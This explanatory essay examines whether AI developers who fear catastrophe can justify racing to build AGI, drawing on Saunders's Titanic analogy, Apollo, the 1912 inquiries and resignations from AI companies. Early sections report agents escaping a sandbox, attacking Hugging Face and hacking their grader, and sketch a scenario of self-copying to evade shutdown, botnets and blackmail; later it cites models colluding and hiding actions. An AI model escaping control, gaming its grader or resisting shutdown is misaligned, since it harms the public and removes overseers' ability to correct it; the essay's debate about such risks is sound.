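# The Titanic analogy in AI safety: can racing to build AGI be justified by the wish to shape it?

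## Why people who fear advanced AI are building it

The Titanic analogy compares building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to building and sailing the liner that sank in 1912. Its best-known source is William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, who said in July 2024 that he had not wanted to work on "the Titanic of AI". The argument is that people who are building advanced AI while believing it could be catastrophic should stop speeding up the work if they mean what they say about the danger. The usual reply is that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, so careful developers should be among the leading ones.

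Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Companies' definitions vary. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or organisation in nearly every domain. The frontier means both the most capable models at a given time and the few companies that make them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

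Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. This is hard because developers don't write a model's goals into it directly. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that "AI is grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, rewarding the behaviour they want, and then run tests to find out what they have made. A model that behaves well in every situation its training covered can still behave badly in a new one. Checking also gets harder as models improve. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's.

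Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the extreme case as a system that designs and develops its own successor without people. The worry is that this process could outpace alignment work.

### How people could lose control

An incident in July 2026 shows how a chain of events leading to serious harm might begin. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that act on computers by themselves, escaped the environment OpenAI had set up for them and, without being asked to, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader" that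 scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

Suppose a later swarm has the same tendencies and much more skill. Its training has taught it that its score is what matters, so it targets the machine that does the scoring. It also copies itself onto outside computers, because agents that are switched off cannot finish the job. The company notices and shuts down its own servers, but the copies elsewhere keep running. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Axios reported that Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, has described a further stage in which agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Pachocki expects some agents to bargain with, trick or blackmail people. If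 the agents can also do AI research, they improve while the people trying to remove them fall behind. Even if the agents hate no one, people eventually cannot take back the machines, money and electricity the agents use, however much that use harms people.

The later links in the chain are conjecture, and any of them could fail. Pachocki notes that the safety training held in part even in July, when the agents broke some rules but kept to one against manipulating people. Still, some of those closest to the work take the worst outcome seriously. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. His figure is a judgement, since nobody has a way to measure the risk. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

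### How OpenAI and Anthropic began

These fears predate the companies. In early 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, argued publicly that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles messages released through Musk's later lawsuit and by OpenAI itself. In June Altman proposed a project to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". By November he was planning bylaws that would require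 the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

The public announcement that December was calmer. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit with $1 billion in commitments, and said human-level AI could do society immense good, or immense damage "if built or used incorrectly". It said that when such AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI's website as wanting AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely"; the site now reads just "as possible". The rivalry is plainer in the emails, where Musk told a colleague in February 2016 that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

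Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that around 2017 the company came to see computing power as the main driver of progress and sought far more of it than it had planned, because it believed this was the only way to be at the frontier and "influence the impacts of AGI". He says OpenAI is now pushing towards recursive self-improvement for the same reason, as the only way to stay at the frontier. He also stresses that he is not saying a great acceleration of the field is the right collective choice. OpenAI has thus cited its wish to shape the technology to justify one step after another towards building it, including a step that Pachocki himself has doubts about.

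Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that the group left mainly because it felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. The founders had produced some of the progress that worried them. Members of the group had developed the scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data, and had led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model.

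Anthropic said it was building still larger models because safety research needs them. It argued in 2023 that some of the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. In the same document, the company admitted that research motivated by safety could bring dangerous technology into use sooner, but it said that too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

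OpenAI's founders believed that Google should not be left to lead AI development, and Anthropic's founders believed the same of OpenAI. Each founding also added another well-funded competitor, so critics charge that the people warning of the danger are also creating it. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 with a prospectus that warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". It is unclear from this history alone whether he is right to worry, because without these two companies the field might have moved more slowly, or just as fast with less care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei answers that the risk has no fixed size and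 depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI.

### Where things stand in late 2026

AI models have become very capable and now do a large part of the labour of AI research. In September an unreleased OpenAI model produced a proof for one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems, Axios reported. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's own model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the company's merged code. By mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). These figures measure activity, and people still set the priorities. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range also needed at least one human intervention. Meanwhile the companies' own leaders are asking for slower progress. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved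 alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Amodei called for a slowdown that same month, and *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that two of his rivals supported the call. On 30 November Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all called for limits or oversight within hours of one another, but *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, noted that there were still no new laws. The American government has its own reason to hesitate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China would not.

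### The question, and three versions of it

If someone believes that advanced AI has a substantial chance of ending in catastrophe, can wanting to make that catastrophe less likely justify helping to build it? The question does not arise for people who think the danger is negligible. They may be wrong about the danger, but they are not acting against their own beliefs.

Arguing that the wish to shape AGI justifies racing to build it involves comparing a future in which the careful developer takes part with one in which it stays out. Better safety research and influence over rivals and governments count in favour of taking part, while the extra risk a developer causes by speeding up the whole field counts against it. Some people also hold that it can be wrong to contribute to a grave danger even when the comparison favours taking part. These considerations differ depending on who is asking,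 and the debate often treats three versions of the question as one.

An AI company decides whether to train its next model, and its releases change what competitors do. Its justification for building AGI therefore has to account for the money it draws into the field, the rivals it spurs on, and the chance that its own model is the one that goes wrong.

**May a person work at a company building AGI?** One employee controls much less than the company does, and somebody else might fill the post. An engineer who speeds up training also has a different effect on the world from a researcher who looks for deception in finished models. Someone could think a company should never have existed and still see good reason to join its safety team now that it does. The position can be awkward, as Hubinger's case shows. He gave his estimate while publicly supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned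 and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

**May anyone speed it up?** This version of the question applies to investors, chip makers and governments as well as AI companies. In principle, a company can work near the frontier without pushing it forward. Anthropic says it did something like this with the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and kept for safety research. It began to release Claude only when the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. So one can consistently accept that a careful company may build AI but deny that it may accelerate the field. In practice, it is hard to build AI near the frontier without accelerating the field, because rivals have a reason to hurry when they see a strong competitor just behind them.

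Saunders's remark was about his own job, so it belongs to the second version, but the argument that has developed around it is mostly about the third.

### Two camps and the people between them

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns against a race to superintelligence, divided the AI safety community into two camps in 2025. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically argue that superintelligence is inevitable, for reasons such as capitalism, weak regulation or China, and that it would be better if their own company or country built it first. Camp B says "don't race to superintelligence", typically because its members expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable or to lead to tyranny or extinction. Tegmark saw two public statements as a way to tell the camps apart. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement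 that named extinction as a risk of AI. When Tegmark invited the heads of the American frontier companies to sign a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, none did.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, rejects this framing as counterproductive. One weakness of the division is that Camp A combines a forecast (someone will build it) with a preference (let it be us), and plenty of people hold only one of the two. Some think the race is extremely hard to stop but want to stop it anyway. Others want governments to agree on a slowdown but, until that happens, would prefer that a comparatively careful developer not drop out alone. The 1,386 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July are hard to place in either camp. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated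 AI research, arguing that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Tegmark also linked Camp A to voluntary commitments and Camp B to binding standards, like those that keep a medicine off the market until independent experts approve it. That link has weakened, at least in public. Amodei now says of safety rules that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, is sceptical of such appeals. He wrote in September that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory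 outside audits.

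## What the Titanic comparison says, and how far the history supports it

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years as a research engineer, first on its Alignment team and then on Superalignment, the group meant to prepare for systems smarter than people. The Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024) lists his fields as alignment and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He resigned on 15 February 2024. After a long conversation with him, the AI critic Gary Marcus reported in *Scoop* that Saunders worried about how OpenAI or any other company would release later, more dangerous systems, and about one person at the top being able to decide for everybody. Marcus also reported that no particular product had frightened him.

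Saunders made the comparison on the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's podcast, on 3 July 2024 according to Inquirer Tech's *Former OpenAI employee*. He said that while at OpenAI he sometimes asked himself whether its path was "more like the Apollo program or more like the Titanic". People may have called the Titanic unsinkable, he said, but it had too few lifeboats, and many people died as a result. Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* also reports that he accused OpenAI of "prioritizing getting out newer, shinier products", much as White Star Line, the ship's owner, had done in seeking bigger liners than its competitors. Saunders was most unsettled that OpenAI was on course to change the world yet had priorities "more like a product company" when it released things.

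According to Windows Central's *A former OpenAI employee left*, one lifeboat the former employee had in mind would be to delay the launch of a new language model so that researchers had time to look for the harm it could do. The disaster might be a large cyberattack or a biological weapon.

Saunders's model for handling risk properly was Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the Moon in 1969. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, NASA had enough redundancy and adapted well enough to bring the crew home. When Business Insider pointed out that Apollo had its own safety failings, Saunders replied that nobody could develop a new technology "with zero risk", and that he wanted OpenAI to take "all possible reasonable steps".

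### Why he left

Saunders gave his fullest account of his reasons in *Principles for the AGI Race*, an essay he published later that summer. It describes an argument inside OpenAI over its Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring how dangerous a model is. The highest risk level, "Critical", covered things like a new biological threat that could kill millions. The first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be at that level, and a senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues pushed OpenAI to promise not to release such a model until it had reduced the risk, and OpenAI made the promise. Saunders gives the company credit for that, but the chief executive still had the main say on whether a model was safe enough and could overrule the internal advisory group.

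He lost more trust in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and then took him back. The exit paperwork confirmed his fears. Under its terms, departing employees could lose equity worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI rolled back those terms after they became public.

In September, Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4 (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He also said that the leaders of Superalignment had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. He had left because he no longer believed that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own, and he added that the whole industry had an incentive to hurry.

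### An argument about how to build AGI

To see what follows from the comparison, it helps to match up the parts. The ship is an AI system that could hurt a great many people. Its builder and owner are the AI company, and its captain is whoever at the company decides when to release a model and how fast to go on. The passengers are the public. Iceberg warnings are evidence that danger is close, such as a worrying test result, an objection from the safety staff, or an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Lifeboats are whatever limits the damage once something has gone wrong. (Saunders's own example, a delayed release, is really more like slowing down near ice.)

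The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI is building systems that could do catastrophic harm to people outside the company.
2. Anyone who builds such a thing has to prepare for failure before putting it into use, and has to slow down when warnings come.
3. OpenAI puts new products ahead of that preparation, and its safety staff can't make it change course.
4. People shouldn't go on lending their skills to a dangerous project that behaves like this.

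So Saunders was right to leave. But these premises don't rule out building AGI. The third premise is a factual claim about one company in 2024, and a company could make it false by behaving better, which is what careful developers say they are doing.

The choice of Apollo makes this clearer. Apollo was a dangerous project and a race. President Kennedy set a deadline for it in 1961 because the Soviet Union was ahead in space. If Saunders would have been content to work for an Apollo of AI, he thought that racing to build a dangerous technology could be acceptable.

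In his essay, Saunders imagines himself as a physicist in the 1940s who joins the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from getting the atomic bomb first, and who hopes he would have resigned once it was clear that Hitler would not get it. He defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad, on the grounds that it is better for the world if you win than if someone else does. He doesn't forbid racing, but he asks racers to write down the conditions under which they would stop, find out how close their rivals really are, weigh the harm of a rival's victory against the risks of racing, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. He could see almost no sign of any of this at OpenAI. Even so, he thought it unrealistic for an AI company to shut down, and wrote that this "wouldn't help anyways". He would rather have seen it stop making models more capable and work on making existing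 ones reliable.

His remark soon came to stand for a broader argument. The OECD's *Former OpenAI Engineer Warns of Impending AI Catastrophe* lists a burst of Spanish-language coverage from February 2025, including a headline that had him comparing AI itself, rather than OpenAI, to the sinking. The broader argument keeps the first premise and changes the rest. Its new premises are that nobody knows how to make lifeboats for superintelligence, that the first serious failure might be the last, and that competition will push every company to sail anyway. The conclusion is that a better captain doesn't help much, so people who accept these premises should stop helping the ships go faster, even if they hope to steer.

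Saunders made part of this argument himself when he told senators that "no one knows how to ensure that AGI systems will be safe and controlled". He concluded that the United States needed outside testing, an independent oversight body and protection for whistleblowers. To reach the broader conclusion, a critic also has to show that safety work can't catch up while companies race, and that a careful company among the leaders adds at least as much danger by racing as it removes. The history of the Titanic can't prove either claim, but it can show how competent people with a good record came to run a ship into an iceberg they had reason to expect.

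### What the inquiries of 1912 found

A United States Senate committee and a British court under Lord Mersey, the Wreck Commissioner, both investigated the sinking. The Titanic did have too few lifeboats. They had places for 1,178 people, or 54% of the 2,201 aboard. If the ship had carried its legal maximum of 3,547 people, the boats would have held a third of them.

Yet White Star had broken no rule. *Board of Trade's Administration*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, explains that the Board of Trade, the ministry that regulated British shipping, set the number of lifeboats by a ship's tonnage. Its table dated from 1894, when the largest emigrant steamer afloat was just under 13,000 tons, and the top category was "10,000 and upwards". The Titanic was 46,328 tons. The rules required lifeboat places for 962 people on any ship in that category, so White Star had provided over 200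 more than it had to.

Sir Alfred Chalmers, who advised the Board on nautical matters until 1911, told the court why he had not changed the table. Atlantic liners were the safest way to travel in the world, he said, and the state should not impose new rules "as long as the record was a clean one". He argued that newer ships were stronger and had wireless, and that more boats would clutter the decks and need extra crew who would have nothing else to do. His final reason, "and not the least", was that the owners were already exceeding the rules voluntarily. Mersey saw much force in these arguments but did not think they excused the delay.

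The Board had begun to reconsider its lifeboat rules before the disaster. In February 1911 its principal ship surveyor, a Mr Archer, drafted a scale that would have given the Titanic enough boats for everyone aboard on the night it sank. He also proposed letting ships with good watertight compartments carry fewer boats, which would have reduced the Titanic's lifeboat capacity to 1,750 people. He wanted to encourage owners to build a ship so well that it would be "her own lifeboat", though he changed his mind after the disaster. The Board passed the question to an advisory committee, and the old rules were still in force when the Titanic sailed in April 1912.

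White Star did more than the law required, and an official took the efforts of companies like it as a reason to leave the law unchanged. A careful AI company that exceeds weak rules could have the same effect without meaning to. It can try to avoid this by campaigning for stricter rules, as Amodei now does, but White Star's example doesn't show whether that works.

More boats alone would not have been enough, either. The British inquiry's *Findings of the Court* put the number rescued at 712, 466 fewer than the boats could hold. At least eight boats left without a full load. Many passengers didn't believe at first that they were in danger, and the officers weren't sure how much weight the boats could bear. The United States Senate Inquiry's *Abandoning Ship* describes great indecision and no system for loading. The crew had little practice. J. Bruce Ismay, White Star's managing director,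 told the senators that the ship had only six to seven hours of trials and had never run at full speed, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight Titanic* (2023). In the only drill at Southampton or on the voyage, the crew lowered two boats.

The Titanic itself was sound, and the British inquiry's *Powers of the Board re Design of Vessels* calls it efficiently designed "to meet the contingencies which she was intended to meet". The iceberg pierced the side in several places, from the bow back to the boiler rooms, and the ship was not designed to withstand that. AI developers face a similar difficulty when they test a model against the dangers they have thought of.

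### The ice warnings and the speed

The British inquiry's *Messages Received* recounts five wireless messages about ice that reached the Titanic on 14 April. Captain Smith handed one to Ismay, who kept it for much of the afternoon. Two apparently never left the wireless room. The more important of these came from the steamer Mesaba two hours before the collision and described heavy pack ice and many large icebergs around the ship's position. The operator was busy sending passengers' telegrams and probably put it aside. Still, the captain and at least three of his officers knew that evening that they were heading into ice. They told the lookouts to watch for it and carried on at about 22 knots.

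Mersey (1912), in *Report of the Court*, found that the Titanic's "excessive speed" had caused the collision. But according to the British inquiry's *Action That Should Have Been Taken*, liners on this route had for at least a quarter of a century kept their course and speed near ice on clear nights, trusting to a sharp lookout. No accidents had resulted, so experience seemed to justify the practice. Mersey suspected that it owed more to competition and passengers' demand for fast crossings than to the judgement of seamen. He would not blame Captain Smith, because Smith had done only what other skilled captains would have done. Daugherty writes that this disappointed some observers, who had expected harsher criticism of the captain.

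The Titanic was not chasing a speed record, despite the popular story. Mersey rejected that story, and the British inquiry's *Speed of the Ship* notes that the ship never reached its maximum speed on the crossing. It could not have set a record anyway, because it was capable of about 23 knots and the Mauretania, owned by White Star's rival Cunard, had crossed at an average of 26. White Star competed on size and comfort, so Saunders was right about the rivalry over bigger ships.

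The story that the Titanic was billed as unsinkable is partly a myth. Trade publications had called the ship "practically" unsinkable, and White Star's publicity said it was designed to be unsinkable as far as possible. The builder, Harland & Wolff, made no such claim. Passengers seem to have paid little attention to the qualifications, since many survivors remembered thinking that the ship could not sink.

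Evidence from 1912 suggests that White Star was an ordinary company that did somewhat more than the law required, in an industry where a dangerous habit had not yet killed anyone. Saunders made it sound unusually careless in his podcast remark. The evidence fits his Senate testimony about incentives across the AI industry better than his complaint about OpenAI. It also gives the broader argument some support, because if the fault lay in a practice that competition had made normal, replacing Captain Smith with another good captain would probably have changed nothing.

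### The fire on Apollo 1

Apollo's record is also more mixed than the contrast suggests. On 27 January 1967 three astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, were rehearsing a launch in their capsule on top of a rocket. Because the rocket held no fuel, NASA had not classed the test as hazardous. But the cabin contained a lot of flammable material, and NASA had filled it with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which many materials burn fiercely. When a fire broke out, the pressure held the inward-opening hatch shut, and all three men died.

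NASA then stopped crewed Apollo flights for twenty months. Its engineers designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, stripped out much of the flammable material and replaced the pure oxygen on the launch pad with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. The programme still landed people on the Moon before Kennedy's deadline. This is some evidence that a careful racer can stop without losing, but NASA also had some luck. Three months after the fire, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when his Soyuz spacecraft crashed, and the Soviet Union also flew no crews for a year and a half.

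The hurry did not end with the fire. In December 1968 NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on the first crewed flight of the Saturn V rocket, partly because it feared the Soviet Union would get there first. The lunar module wasn't ready, so Apollo 8 went without one. Sixteen months later, the crew of Apollo 13 survived an explosion by sheltering in their lunar module and using its engine, oxygen and power. The same explosion on Apollo 8's way to the Moon would very likely have killed everyone aboard. Saunders's example of good redundancy therefore comes from a programme that had flown to the Moon without that redundancy when it was in a hurry.

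His contrast still has some value. NASA stopped in the middle of a race and fixed what had gone wrong. But it did so only after three astronauts had died, and in that respect Apollo looks rather like the shipping industry after 1912.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The Titanic's passengers chose to sail, though they misjudged the risk, partly because of White Star's publicity. Apollo's astronauts were volunteers, most of them test pilots, who understood the danger much better. If an AI company builds something that could kill everyone, nobody can opt out of the risk. The analogy fails here, which strengthens the critic's case. Saunders raised the point with the senators when he said that the public must have a part in deciding about risks that an organisation imposes on everyone.

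The sinking led to safety reforms, but only after about 1,490 people had died. The British inquiry's *Recommendations* included lifeboats for everyone on board, weekly drills, a wireless watch day and night, a moderate speed or a change of course near ice, and an international conference. The conference met in London and produced the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea in January 1914, though the First World War kept the convention from taking effect as planned. Shipping lines had started making changes before the convention. The United States Senate Inquiry's *Recommendations* mention that many were already adding boats for everyone and advertising the fact, so the companies had begun to compete over safety.

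People usually make a technology safe by correcting it after accidents. They couldn't do that after human extinction, which also strengthens the critic's case if extinction is the danger. This matters less for the kind of disaster Saunders described on the podcast, because people would survive a large cyberattack and could tighten the rules afterwards. Smaller incidents like the one in July 2026 may also give companies and governments a chance to learn before anything worse happens, provided that they act on these warnings, as the Titanic's officers mostly failed to do with theirs.

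In 1886 a Board of Trade committee pointed out that lifeboats in mid-Atlantic would save few lives unless other ships or the shore were near. The Titanic's 712 survivors lived because the Carpathia came for them. After a global catastrophe, no one from outside could come to the rescue. "More lifeboats" is therefore poor advice for risks on that scale, where safety depends almost entirely on preventing the catastrophe.

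Captain Smith's excuse doesn't fit AI companies well either. Mersey cleared him because a quarter of a century of safe crossings had given him no reason to think that keeping up speed near ice was a bad practice. Mersey added that the same behaviour in any later case would "without doubt be negligence". The heads of AI companies have no such record, and several have said in public that their products could end in catastrophe. A defender can answer that icebergs certainly exist, whereas the danger from superintelligence is a matter of judgement. That is a fair reply from someone who doubts the danger, but it is not much use to a careful developer who has already accepted it.

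The most serious weakness in the critic's argument is that other ships would have sailed. If White Star had kept the Titanic in port, Cunard and the German lines would have kept crossing the same ice at full speed, because no captain yet understood the danger. A disaster, followed by rules for everyone, ended the practice. The analogy therefore supports common rules much better than it supports one company dropping out.

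Staying in port would have saved the Titanic's passengers. An AI company can't protect its passengers the same way, because everyone is in effect aboard every company's ship at once. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped, the same people would still be exposed to whatever the others built. But for the same reason, each new company adds another ship that could sink with everyone aboard.

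## What people who resigned from AI companies argued

William Saunders left OpenAI because he thought it was careless. Others have resigned because they think the whole race is reckless, whoever leads it, and one person who left recently blames the belief that a well-meaning company has to stay ahead. The difference matters because someone who only thinks OpenAI is careless can still build AGI at a more careful company.

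### Leaving a careless company

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the company's Superalignment team together, and both resigned in May 2024. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Leike's complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team that same week. Leike joined Anthropic later that month to continue his alignment research, and Lazzaro (2024) suggested that distrust of Altman might be helping Anthropic to recruit.

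Leike's resignation therefore gives little support to the view that people worried about AGI should stay out of the race. It arguably supports the opposite view, since he could take his work to a more careful company only because one existed, and that company was also building frontier models.

People have also left over particular uses of AI. An OpenAI researcher who resigned in February 2026 warned that the technology could manipulate users in ways nobody yet has the tools to understand (CNN, 2026). Alex Turner, who writes online as turntrout, left Google DeepMind because Google was selling AI to the military "without restrictions against killer robots or mass spying", which he considered a breach of DeepMind's founding promise. A company could meet objections like these by changing its policies while still building more capable models.

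### Leaving the race

When Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he was leaving OpenAI after four years, he called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". Fortune (2025) also quoted him as saying that no lab had a solution to alignment, and that "the faster we race, the less likely that anyone finds one in time".

The best-known resignation of this kind is Jacob Coxon's. He was 27 and had worked for three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he moved to Anthropic in 2026 because he considered it more cautious, and on 8 September he announced in seven posts on X that he was leaving the industry.

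Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit their fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI kept building it because they had not really absorbed what was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic had, but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

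Coxon thinks Anthropic's efforts are genuine, The Straits Times reported, but he doesn't believe any company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people unless there is government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. This is close to the broader version of the Titanic argument, in which a better captain doesn't help much.

He also wrote that trying to solve alignment at speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". By that standard, Anthropic would have to show both that it would do better than OpenAI and that no slower path is open to everybody. He objected to a private company making this decision, writing that a gamble of this size "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (an office chat program).

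Coxon said that the break-in at Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs to pace development more viable, and that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. So it is a little unfair of Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, to complain that Coxon failed to say what anyone should do about the danger. But Coxon didn't explain how to get such a ban, and his argument depends on getting one. If coordination turns out to be impossible, there may be no better trajectory, and the question of who should lead the race comes back.

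According to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Anthropic officially replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets. Anthropic's statement would have been a fair answer to a complaint like Leike's, but it doesn't address Coxon's, because he had already granted that Anthropic takes the danger seriously.

Some critics questioned Coxon's experience. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reports that the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised he could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had been at Anthropic only since the summer, and he had worked on making models capable rather than on alignment. But colleagues who knew the safety work supported his account. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called it "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who leads the company's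 Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that senior staff at AI developers tend to be more worried than junior staff. In his view, commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors stop the companies from slowing down. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic.

These colleagues confirmed Coxon's description of the company more than his conclusion about it. Hubinger, the company's alignment lead, wrote that "Jacob is correct here", but his own estimate of the risk covers the next ten years, well past the end of the decade. He also called the risk from current models low, and he and the others still worked there.

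Within a week of Coxon's posts, two safety researchers from Google DeepMind explained their own departures. Life.ru's *Эксперт по безопасности ИИ ушёл из Google DeepMind из-за страха за человечество* (2026) reported that Bilal Chughtai had left in July. He argued that researchers still know very little about how to make AI systems reliably want what people want, and that capabilities are improving faster than alignment. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he asked companies to compete less hard, be more open and agree on a pace that society can absorb.

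The other, Josh Engels, had enjoyed his job at DeepMind. He turned down offers from OpenAI and Anthropic and joined METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Engels thought that safe recursive self-improvement could bring enormous benefits, but that nobody yet knew how to make systems safe enough to attempt it. He pointed to models that had colluded, hacked into companies and hidden what they were doing. None of these incidents was especially dangerous by itself, he said, but together they showed that current systems weren't aligned well enough.

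These people's next moves fit their arguments. Leike, who distrusted OpenAI, joined a competitor. Coxon, who distrusted the race to build AGI, left the industry, and Engels joined an organisation that tests models but isn't trying to build the best one.

### Zarkesh's letter

Coxon treated Anthropic's belief that nobody else will act responsibly as something that traps the company. Shaya Zarkesh thinks the company also has an interest in holding that belief. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, did research on training models to use computers, and rose to lead a team that built research infrastructure. He quit in about September 2026, partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed". On 1 December he published an open letter to his former colleagues.

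In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic's founders sincerely believed the world would be better off if the people developing AGI understood its risks and would make real sacrifices to avoid them. He once shared this belief. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, he argues, keeping it ahead looks altruistic. Any safety measure that might make it fall behind then has a moral downside as well as a commercial one, because it could hand the lead to somebody worse. This makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay ahead. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked the company's position.

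He thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company wasn't sure whether to do capabilities research. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually, he says, it came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He lists Anthropic's former commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions as one of the safety policies that gave way to competition.

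According to the same argument, much of Anthropic's justification for pushing the frontier is that it can't trust anyone else to lead. That justification would weaken if its rivals turned out to be reasonably responsible, so Anthropic has an incentive to go on thinking badly of them, especially of Altman and OpenAI. When a rival does something for safety, people at Anthropic have a reason to see it as insincere.

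Zarkesh believes the same incentive works on individuals. People who join Anthropic out of altruism find it very uncomfortable to think their work may be doing harm. He found it unsettling himself, and he saw only after leaving how far he had been reasoning towards the answer he wanted. He describes a position in which "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions".

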